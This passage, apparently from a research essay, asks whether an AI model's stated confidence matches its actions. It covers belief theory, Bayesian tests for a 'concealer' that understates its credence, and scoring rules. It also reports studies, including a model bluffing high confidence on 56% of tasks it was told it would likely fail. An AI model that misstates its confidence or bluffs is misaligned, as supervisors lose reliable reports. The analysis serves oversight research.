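*A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević 2025) instead compares probabilities directly. An answer can count as a belief if it is more than t times as probable as its equally informative rivals, where a higher t means a more cautious believer. For the assistant, version 14 is three times as probable as version 15, so version 14 qualifies for any t below 3. On both accounts, what someone believes depends on the question being asked. Jovićević illustrates this with an urn of 45 blue, 30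 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles. One may answer "I think it's blue" when asked what colour a randomly drawn marble is, but should answer "I think it's not" when asked whether it is blue or not.

This can make an honest agent look inconsistent. Suppose the assistant's credences were 40% for version 14 and 25%, 20% and 15% for the other three versions. If one engineer asked which version the server runs, the assistant could answer "I think it's version 14." If another then asked whether it runs version 14, the assistant could answer "I don't think it's version 14" without having changed its mind. A supervisor who compared only the answers would think they contradicted each other.

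Alston leans towards a stronger view of belief, on which unqualified belief excludes all doubt and ordinary language has other phrases for lesser states, such as "thinking it more likely than not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person with one ticket in a large, fair lottery, who may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the matter as open. If this person doesn't believe the ticket will lose, then a high probability alone is not enough for belief, let alone a probability of 25%.

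On the strong view, believing p means having no doubt about p, so professing doubt is denying belief and the third premise is true. But the second premise is then clearly false, because the captain relies on a play despite having doubts, and so does an assistant that writes a script at 60% confidence. On the weak view, the second premise is more plausible, since agents often rely on their best guess, though the planner and the attorney remain exceptions. However, the third premise is then false.

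An intermediate standard for belief doesn't help the argument either. Suppose that believing p means thinking it more likely than not. An assistant with a credence of 60% then believes p, but it has disclosed that belief by reporting 60%. With a credence of 40%, it can rely on p without believing it. The four-step argument seems convincing only if "believe" has a weak sense in the second premise and a strong one in the third.

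### Sincere judgement and contrary conduct

So far the agent's words and conduct have come from one coherent set of credences and goals, but people are not always this consistent. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben realises that he needs another route but drives to the bridge the next two mornings anyway. Kaipeng is a convinced Stoic who sincerely judges that death is not bad, yet he trembles on the battlefield. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but an insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student than from a white one.

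None of the three is lying, and what they believe is disputed. Schwitzgebel sorts the answers that other philosophers have given to similar cases:

- Zimmerman and Gendler side with the judgement, so that Ben believes the bridge is closed and mere habit takes him there. Gendler calls the habit-like state an "alief".
- Hunter sides with the conduct, so that Ben believes the bridge is open.
- Rowbottom holds that the person switches from one belief to the other.
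- Gertler holds that the person has both beliefs at once.

Schwitzgebel rejects all four. Believing something involves many dispositions to act, react, infer and speak, and a person can have some of them without the rest. Ben is then in an *in-between* state, where it is not quite right to say either that he believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel compares this to a computer that almost always runs well but tends to crash after a print job. Someone who asks whether the computer is stable needs to hear those details instead of a yes or no.

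Hunter's view supports the accusation most, since it implies that Ben is wrong about his own belief when he says that the bridge is closed. Even so, he isn't hiding anything, because he would be as surprised as anyone to find himself at the barrier.

An assistant could similarly report 60% whenever someone asks and still write every script for version 14 without checking, because most of the scripts in its training data were written for that version. Paglieri discusses a driver who sets out for a restaurant and absent-mindedly heads home, and concludes that such routines express neither belief nor acceptance, because reasons play no part in them. If the assistant's choice of version is such a routine, the script is poor evidence of what the assistant thinks about the server. Schwitzgebel's advice to describe the dispositions in detail is useful here. A supervisor who knows that the assistant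 reports 60% when asked, never checks before a routine migration, and does check before deleting data knows what to expect from it without having to settle whether it believes p.

### "Version 14, but I am not certain"

G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that a person cannot sensibly say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". The sentence could be true, since people forget where they have been, but asserting it seems absurd whatever belief turns out to be. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. If relying on a claim were like asserting it, a model that relied on p while denying that it believed p would be doing something like what Moore described.

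The assistant's remark, "Probably version 14, but I am not certain", isn't odd, because the speaker presents version 14 as likely and then says that it is no more than likely. "It's version 14, but I am not certain that it is" does sound wrong, and many philosophers take this as evidence that asserting something requires knowledge or certainty. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre agree about assertion but think that belief requires much less.

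Mandelkern and Dorst argue that assertion is as weak as belief and that something else must explain why the flat version sounds wrong. They point out that people often make flat statements on thin evidence. If 98 people have accepted an invitation and each is 99% likely to come, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will come is only 37%. Yet "ninety-eight" is a normal answer to "How many guests will there be?" On a game show, a contestant who has just admitted to not knowing when a war began can still say "The war started in 1760". Critics can reply that such statements are predictions or guesses, which follow looser rules than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has found a way to tell the two apart without already assuming the stricter rules for assertion.

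The dispute matters when a model's plan contains sentences as well as code. An assistant might tell an engineer that there is about a 60% chance the server runs version 14, then write "The server runs version 14" in the migration document. These statements conflict on the strict view of assertion, but on the weak view the document only states the assistant's best guess. On either view, "This plan assumes version 14" would serve readers better because it clearly states a working assumption rather than a certainty.

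Language models recognise Moore's paradox. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They followed each of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", with Moore's ending ("but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("but that's okay") or a contradiction ("but it isn't"). The models had to judge whether each sentence made sense when a speaker named Robin sincerely said it. Overall, they accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least, which is also how people rank them.

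The models were reacting to more than a familiar string of words. Rewording the sentences generally did not make them more acceptable. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding a comment, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by an average of 40 points in models that answered directly and 53 points in models that reasoned first. This is correct, because reading a sentence aloud does not commit the reader to believing it.

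The models did less well on a further test, in which Zheng and colleagues asked each one how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations Robin could be in when saying them. A model that worked out what an utterance meant by thinking about the speaker would give matching answers, but most models didn't. They accepted that Robin could be saying Moore's sentence in situations where they also said Robin would never say it, and reasoning made this more common. Some models' written reasoning mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

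The experiment concerned Robin's statements rather than the models' own, and its sentences denied belief rather than certainty, so it cannot show whether a model's own reports match what it relies on. But it gives a reason not to assume that they match, because a model can identify "p, but I don't believe p" as absurd without applying the underlying rule to a speaker, and perhaps without applying it to itself.

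### The accusation in terms of degrees

The argument can do without the word "believe". What matters to a supervisor is whether the assistant was more confident than it said, and this can be put as a comparison of two numbers:

1. The assistant relied on p where doing so was sensible only with a credence of at least t.
2. The assistant chose sensibly, given its goals and what it knew about the stakes.
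3. It reported a credence r that was lower than t.
4. So its credence in p was higher than it reported, by at least t − r.

For an assistant that could have declined, t is the minimum confidence needed to act. If the stakes set t at 80%, running the script after reporting 60% implies that the report understated the assistant's confidence by at least 20 points, whereas a t of 50% would make the action consistent with the report.

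This version also handles the counterexamples to the original. The planner relies on the highest possible costs, but t is tiny for that assumption, so the planner can budget cautiously while thinking such costs very unlikely. The captain has to line up the defence somehow and, if every wrong guess is equally bad, needs only to think the expected play more likely than any other.

Professed uncertainty without a number is harder to assess, because the supervisor has to decide which credences the words cover. If "I'm not sure" can describe any credence up to 90%, it conflicts with running the script only when failure does more than nine times as much harm as success does good. "I have no idea" covers a narrower range. It suggests that the assistant finds the four versions about equally likely, with a credence of about 0.25 in each. If the assistant could have declined, relying on version 14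 is then suspicious even at equal stakes, where t is 0.5.

The second premise of the new argument is the weak one, because conduct that comes from habit or from misjudging the harm doesn't set a lower limit on the agent's credence. Schwitzgebel raises the deeper problem that a single number often poorly describes a mind with conflicting dispositions. If an assistant's answers and its code draw on different internal states, there may be no single credence for its report to understate. Even if there is one and the report understates it, the assistant may still have been sincere, because an agent can act on information it cannot report.

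## What a single use of a claim can show

Suppose an agent has a definite credence and can report it. How much should a script for version 14 count against a report of 60%? Suppose two assistants both say 60%, but one is honest and has a credence of 0.6, while the other is a concealer with a credence of 0.99. Before seeing the script, the supervisor thinks there is a 5% chance of dealing with the concealer.

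### The choice and its success

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If we divide the probability under concealment by the probability under honesty, a ratio above 1 raises the suspicion of concealment, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

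Both assistants have to target some version, and both think version 14 is the most likely, so each writes the script for version 14 with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is 1/1 = 1, so the supervisor should still put the chance of concealment at 5%.

A working script is slight evidence that the assistant is a concealer. The concealer is right 99% of the time and the honest assistant, if calibrated, 60% of the time, so a success is 0.99/0.6 = 1.65 times as likely from a concealer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 1.65 raises the probability of concealment from 5% to about 8%. Out of 1,000 such assistants, the script would work for nearly all of the 50 concealers and 570 of the 950 honest ones, so a supervisor who accused every assistant whose script worked would be wrong about 92% of the time.

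A more confident concealer would hardly change this. A concealer can be right at most 100% of the time, so after a report of 60%, the ratio for one success is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Repeated successes are stronger evidence than a single one, because the ratios of independent items multiply. Six successes out of six raise the suspicion to just over 50%. Ten out of ten have a ratio of about 150 and raise it to 89%, since about 45 of the 50 concealers would have such a record, but only 6 of the 950 honest assistants would. Ten scripts for the same server count as only one success, because they are not independent and all rely on the same fact.

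One wrong answer counts strongly against this particular concealer, who errs only once in 100 items. Its ratio is 0.01/0.4, or 1/40, so nine successes and one failure raise the suspicion from 5% to only 11%. But a concealer with a credence of 0.9 would err once in 10 items, which makes the ratio for a failure 1/4, and the same record would raise the suspicion to 34%. A single failure is therefore much stronger evidence against near-certainty than against concealment.

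All these figures assume that the honest assistant is calibrated. An assistant that sincerely says 60% about things it gets right 99% of the time would have the same record as the concealer, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart however many successes they saw.

### A success against long odds

The ceiling on the ratio is 1 divided by the stated confidence, so a success is stronger evidence when the agent gave it less chance. For a concealer with a credence of 0.99 and an initial suspicion of 5%, one success has these effects:

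| Stated confidence | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.65 | 8% |
| 25% | 3.96 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 34% |
| 1% | 99 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 98% |

Suppose the migration needs a three-digit access code. The assistant says all 1,000 possible codes are equally likely, then enters the right one on its first attempt. If it had no information about the code, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,000. Here a single use is enough to justify an investigation, although it doesn't show whether the assistant knew it had the information.

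The supervisor needs to have picked the item in advance. An honest assistant that makes 1,000 independent guesses of this kind has a 63% chance of getting at least one right, so a supervisor who searches its records for a lucky hit will probably find one.

This reasoning also requires honest agents to use probability terms literally. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes a system in which a model labels its claims about its surroundings with words that stand for probabilities. "Unknown" stood for a probability of about 0, but 68% of the claims with that label were true early in training, and 54% were still true late in training. The model used "unknown" partly as a default label. If an honest agent's "no idea" is true 68% of the time, a success has a ratio of only 0.99/0.68, or about 1.5, and raises a 5% suspicion to 7%. Even if only one honest agent in ten used "1 in 1,000" this loosely, the ratio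 would fall from 990 to about 14, and the suspicion would end at 43% instead of 98%.

The access code is a better test than a vague label because the odds of guessing it don't depend on the agent's choice of words. Anyone without information about the code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it.

### A skipped check

Conduct that makes sense only at high confidence can also be revealing before anyone knows whether the claim is true. Suppose a working script is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and a query that reveals the server's version subtracts 0.1. The query is worthwhile when the value of the check, which the formula gives as 2(1 − q), is more than 0.1. This holds at any credence q below 0.95.

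The honest assistant can expect 0.2 from running the script at once, and the concealer can expect 0.98. Both can expect 0.9 from checking first. If an assistant says 60% but skips the check, and it has chosen sensibly, its credence must be at least 95%, so it understated its credence by at least 35 points.

"Sensibly" covers assumptions about competence and values. The assistant has to know that the query is available and correctly weigh the effort it takes. It also has to care about success, failure and effort in the proportions the supervisor has in mind. An assistant trained under a tight step limit might assign a query a penalty of 0.8, and skipping it would then be reasonable at a credence of 0.6.

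The supervisor can put a number on these doubts by asking how often honest assistants skip such checks for innocent reasons. If they do so in a share s of cases, and concealers always skip, the ratio is 1/s:

| Honest assistants that skip the check | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after one skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 84% |
| 5% | 20 | 51% |
| 20% | 5 | 21% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |

This share can be high. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models solving visual puzzles answered on 3 to 68% of the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and their own written belief still named several answers. A skipped check would raise the suspicion to 64% if the share were 3%, but only to 7% if it were 68%.

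Competence varies too, even when the stakes are explicit. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a probability and a table of costs and asked it only to pick the better action. It always did so when it reasoned first, but only 87.7% of the time when it didn't, so roughly one choice in eight made without reasoning would have suggested a credence on the wrong side of the threshold. Models also don't always respond to stakes. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for errors, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they still failed to abstain when abstaining had become the better option.

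A supervisor can reduce these doubts by varying the costs, since one decision tests only one threshold. Sun and colleagues put each question to a model using nine cost tables, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and looked for where its decision changed. If a model assigns a positive label at every threshold up to 0.7 and withholds it at 0.8 and above, its decisions fit a credence between 0.7 and 0.8. GPT-5.5 with reasoning always had a single switching point. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had one in only 45 to 71% of cases, depending on difficulty, and in the rest no single credence could explain all nine decisions.

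The reverse inference is also weaker. A check that the assistant did carry out is poor evidence of honesty, because a concealer that expects scrutiny can run the query for show and lose only 0.08 in expected value.

### What a penalty for single uses would teach

A developer might respond to the apparent mismatch by penalizing the assistant whenever it acts on a claim that it rates as less than 80% likely. The effect depends on what the assistant would lose by changing the probability it reports instead of how it acts.

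Suppose the developer also scores the reports. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An agent with credence q that reports r expects a score of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The agent cannot change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only if r = q. The agent therefore does best by reporting honestly, and misreporting raises its average penalty by (r − q)². A scoring rule that makes honest reports optimal is called *proper*.

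At a credence of 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.28 for a report of 0.8. Overclaiming therefore worsens the expected score by 0.04, so if the fine exceeds 0.04, the honest assistant does better by reporting 0.8.

It could also report honestly and refuse to act. Assume that a working script is again worth 1 and a failed one −1, that points on the Brier score count equally with these values, and that the fine is 0.1. Leaving out the part of the Brier score that the assistant can't change, its options are worth:

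| Credence | Say so and act | Say 80% and act | Say so and refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0 | refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | overclaim |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | overclaim |

Refusing is best for credences between 0.5 and about 0.535, and overclaiming is best from there up to 0.8. The agent now reports 80% for every claim in the upper range. If the credences are spread evenly across that range, only about 67% of those claims are true.

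The rule does little to stop the concealer. With a credence of 0.99, it can raise its report from 60% to 80%, avoid the fine and still understate its credence by 19 points. This also improves its expected Brier score, because misreporting adds only 0.036 to it rather than 0.152. The supervisor now gets the same 80% report from an honest-minded assistant with a credence of 0.6 and a concealer with a credence of 0.99. A successful script still favours concealment by a ratio of 1.65.

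Giving the Brier score more weight narrows the problem but doesn't remove it. If the developer multiplies the score by k and the fine is f, an assistant still gains by overclaiming when its credence is below 80% by less than √(f/k). With a fine of 0.1 and a weight of 10, this range is 0.7 to 0.8. At that weight, an assistant with a credence of 0.6 reports honestly and acts despite the fine, until the fine exceeds 0.2 and acting is no longer worth it.

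Boutilier (2011) studies the general problem in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. The forecaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, and an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't remove it. Boutilier proposes a payment that, added to the forecaster's own stake in the decision, produces a proper rule. The fine gives the assistant a similar stake in its report, and the simplest payment that would restore honesty is a refund of the fine.

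A language model has shown the same tendency when its report decided whether it could act. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analysed a game in which an agent reports high or low confidence, a user decides whether to delegate the task, and the agent earns a fee if the user does. They proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user expects honesty, the agent gains by bluffing once, because the user will see a failure after a confident report as an honest mistake. They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The agent in this game was paid for delegation rather than punished for doubt, but an assistant under the fine would also gain by claiming enough confidence to be allowed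 to act.

The Brier calculation assumes that the agent cares only about its average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who might earn as little as 43.75 by reporting truthfully but would certainly earn 75 by reporting 0.5. The truthful report earns more on average, but a sufficiently cautious analyst will report 0.5. Such an agent understates its confidence to avoid risk rather than to hide what it knows. However, training by reward favours whatever earns the most on average, so the calculation is a reasonable guide to what an agent would learn from the fine.

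### Training with scoring rules

The alternative to the fine is to score the answer and the reported confidence, without penalising the agent for acting while in doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted its Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the agent reports p honestly, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². For the database assistant this is 0.36 for version 14 and 0.04 for version 15, so the reward encourages it to name version 14 and say 60%, which the fine would punish.

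Training with the added score improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, a model trained only on correctness was right 63.0% of the time, and one trained with the added score was right 62.1% of the time. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured across ten confidence groups, was 0.37 for the first model and 0.03 for the second. On six other sets of questions, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.21, so the calibration carried over only in part.

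The balance between the two parts of the reward matters, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the Brier score counts double, an honest agent's expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4 it is −0.08, but the agent could get 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. In one of their experiments, doubling the Brier score's weight cut a small model's accuracy from 20% to 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. On one set of mathematics problems accuracy fell almost to zero, while on another it hardly changed. With the Brier score as the only reward, accuracy was close to zero everywhere. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

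This corresponds to refusing to act under the fine. The reward did not explicitly include refusal, but low-confidence attempts had become worth less than giving up, and the model stopped making many of them.

A developer who wants the assistant to act only above 80% confidence can set the penalty for failure at four times the reward for success, without changing how the assistant reports its confidence. An assistant with a credence of 0.6 will then decline regardless of the confidence it states, so it has no reason to report anything other than 60%. The instructions have to state the threshold, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends, because no single model is best for every possible penalty. Tan and colleagues average such penalties over many thresholds and use the agent's stated confidence to determine at which thresholds it answers. They prove that the resulting reward favours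 both best guesses and honest reports. Damani and colleagues' reward is one of these averages, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold t.

### Training words and actions to match

Other developers do reward agreement between reports and actions, and the result depends on whether the reward can change the report or the action. Sun and colleagues trained a model in two turns. The model first reported a probability and earned a reward for accuracy alone. It then saw the costs, chose an action, and earned a separate reward if the action was the best one given its report. Because the reward for agreement applied only to the action, the model had nothing to gain by distorting its report.

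Qwen3-8B, an open model, came to give reports about as accurate as when it was trained on accuracy alone. Llama-3.1-8B benefited less: on one task its squared error fell by 0.013, compared with 0.061 when the researchers trained only the reports. The match between reports and actions was also fragile. In a weather-warning task, training made Qwen's reports more accurate. But when the researchers asked for reports and actions in separate conversations, so that the model could not see its report when it acted, the two agreed 33 percentage points less often than they did for the untrained model.

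Sin and colleagues avoided comparing actions with reports. One of their puzzles hides a red cylinder under one of four cups. After the agent has lifted two cups without finding it, the cylinder is equally likely to be under either of the others. The training program rewards each action according to how likely an ideal player with the same evidence would be to take it. Lifting another cup earns about 0. Naming a cup earns about −7.4, even if the guess is right and whatever the agent has written about its belief, so overclaiming gains nothing.

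This training reduced how often the models answered when the evidence was insufficient and their written belief named several answers, from 3–68% of such turns to 0.1–2.2%. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. When the researchers also rewarded the written belief, accuracy did not improve and the models answered earlier. With this extra reward, one model acted more consistently with what it wrote, but less carefully. When it had written down a single answer although the evidence still allowed several, it gave an answer 95% of the time, compared with 44% without it.

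A fine could make overclaiming more common without changing any single reply. Africa and Mani prove that keeping only the highest-scoring of several sampled replies makes bad behaviour more common if higher-scoring replies are more likely to show it. With a fine above 0.04, a script with an inflated 80% scores better on average than the same script with an honest 60%, so a developer who trained on the highest-scoring replies would select for inflated reports.

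None of these experiments imposed the fine, so the prediction that it teaches overclaiming rests on the calculation and on the model's behaviour in the delegation game. Sin and colleagues' method is the most direct way to discourage reckless action without distorting reports, but it needs a program that can work out what the evidence supports. That is easy in the cups puzzle, but with a real server the supervisor usually doesn't know what the assistant has seen or remembers from training, and the program couldn't distinguish an assistant that secretly knew the version from one that had guessed.

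## How closely models' bets, searches and abstentions follow their stated confidence

A skipped check or a risky script reveals an agent's credence only if the agent acts on it. Researchers test whether language models do this by measuring a model's confidence in a claim, giving it a decision that depends on the claim, and comparing its choice with its confidence.

### Bets, searches and challenges

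In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with action in three fairly small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They measured confidence in three ways, though not every test used all three. They asked the model to state its confidence as a number, read off the probability it gave to "true" rather than "false" as its next word, or asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

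The first test used 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. After measuring each model's confidence, the researchers showed it a market price, which was 45.4% for "yes" in this example, and asked it to bet up to $100 on either side. Betting on "yes" is favourable whenever the model's probability is above the price. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 48% should therefore bet on "yes" here, even though "no" is slightly more likely by its own estimate.

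No model chose the favourable side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. Most of the models could do the betting itself, since six of the seven always chose the right side when the claim was that a fair coin would land heads, priced at 25% or 75%. The bets weren't random either, because each model mostly chose the same sides whether it was told to maximise expected money or a more cautious measure of utility. The mismatch may have arisen because the betting prompt instructed the model to form its own estimate first, with the market price in view, and this second estimate may have differed from the one the researchers had measured.

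In the second test, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told the models to use it only if they were unsure. Models may reasonably differ on what counts as unsure, so Pal and colleagues checked only whether searches became rarer as confidence rose. A score of 1 means they always did, and 0 means there was no relation. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's was close to 0 when it stated its confidence as a number, and so was Llama's when the researchers used next-word probabilities to measure confidence. Models often answered without searching even when their confidence was near zero.

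The third test covered nearly 3,000 questions on code, facts, science and mathematics. After each answer, the researchers told the model it was wrong and recorded whether it gave in. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. When the researchers measured confidence by next-word probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on the same scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 0.04. Llama scored 0.59 when they used repeated sampling instead, so its apparent consistency depended largely on how they measured confidence.

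Better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent. Across all the tests, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and skill at the task, though both figures are rough because each test had at most seven models. Stated numbers and repeated sampling were about equally well calibrated as measures of confidence, but models' actions followed repeated sampling much more closely, with an average consistency of 0.61 compared with 0.36. Pal and colleagues suspect that the mismatches come partly from poor ways of measuring confidence and partly from fragile behaviour, and they doubt that a model has one fixed internal confidence that it acts on.

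### Penalties that models ignore

Unlike the search test, the prompts from Wang and colleagues specified exactly how bad a wrong answer would be. They offered ten models 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

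The models almost never abstained, even when a penalty of 100 times the reward put the threshold L/(1 + L) at 99%. The researchers calculated *policy consistency*, the share of decisions that were right given the model's own stated confidence. They also calculated what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold. The table gives results for five of the models at penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + L so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

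| Model | Mean stated confidence, Humanity's Last Exam | Policy consistency, Humanity's Last Exam | Policy consistency, GPQA | Actual score, Humanity's Last Exam | Score if stated confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 61.9% | 64.5% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40.3% | 42.0% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 25.6% | 16.0% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
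| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19.2% | 0.5% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 11.9% | 16.0% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The first and last rows show the most and least consistent of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that claims to be nearly certain of everything and answers everything is perfectly consistent, even if its judgement is poor. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent, but its stated confidence was off by 73 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

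The scores are evidence against concealment. If the models had known more than they reported, their decisions to answer should have scored higher than their stated confidence implied, and overriding those decisions should have lowered their scores. But overriding them raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. Wang and colleagues accept that a model's true credence might fit its decision to answer better than its stated confidence does. Such a credence would still have been badly mistaken on these questions.

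GPT-5-nano was an exception on the school mathematics problems. Its confidence averaged 81% and was off by about 16 points, and overriding its decisions slightly lowered its score. The model appears to have understated its accuracy, a pattern that either concealment or habitual caution would produce.

Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing. Models do respond to some incentives, though. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered factual questions for 1 point if right, −1 if wrong and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile at a credence of 70% or more. Raising the penalty to 100 raised that threshold to 99.4%, but about 42% of the model's answers were still false. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 reduced that share to 28.5%. The model became more selective, but it should have abstained every time, because a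 correct answer still earned only 1 point.

### Confidence signals that drive abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that confidence does play a part in a model's decision to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in an experiment with up to four phases.

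In phase 1, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, adjusted to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The models could not yet abstain, so the option to do so could not have influenced either measure.

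Phase 2 repeated the questions and added abstention as a fifth option. The prompt stated no payoffs but warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Each additional 10 points of phase 1 confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at a confidence of 77% the model abstained half the time. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of looking up relevant information.

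This correlation could arise without confidence causing the decision, so in phase 3 the researchers changed Gemma's internal state directly. They took 25 questions on which Gemma was confident and 25 on which it was not, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma responded to 500 other questions, a technique called *activation steering*. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

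A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in the model's confidence and 26% to a change in how it turned confidence into a decision. The analysis does not entirely separate the two, because the researchers selected the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of abstaining. The signal they added therefore probably also reflected some of the model's inclination to abstain.

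In phase 4, the researchers explicitly told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they followed the instruction only roughly. If a model followed it exactly, a one-point rise in confidence would offset a one-point rise in the threshold. Instead, it offset a rise of 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. GPT-4o was also cautious overall. At 80% confidence, it should have answered at any threshold up to 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly reacted to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

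In all four models, stated confidence predicted abstention even after the researchers controlled for output probabilities. Stated confidence was, however, worse than output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered contained information about both measures, but no further information about correctness that helped to predict abstention. Its abstentions therefore reflected its confidence rather than hidden knowledge of the right answers.

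*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up, examined what such reports measure. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and chose whether to commit to them or say "I don't know". Kumaran calculated the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to had a higher rating than one it withdrew, and the probability that a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. In the four models that did not reason first, the probability for commitment was higher than the one for correctness by a median of 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for ratings in numbers. When the models' output probabilities were used instead of ratings, the difference was only 0.02. The four reasoning models' stated confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness.

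Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. If so, a report of 60% can predict fairly well what the model will do next, even if it is a poor guide to whether the model is right. When a supervisor finds that such reports don't match accuracy, the model may still be sincerely reporting its readiness to commit rather than a probability.

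### One degree of belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's various answers about a case fit a single degree of belief. They used nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease and should be tested for it;
- whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf;
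- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

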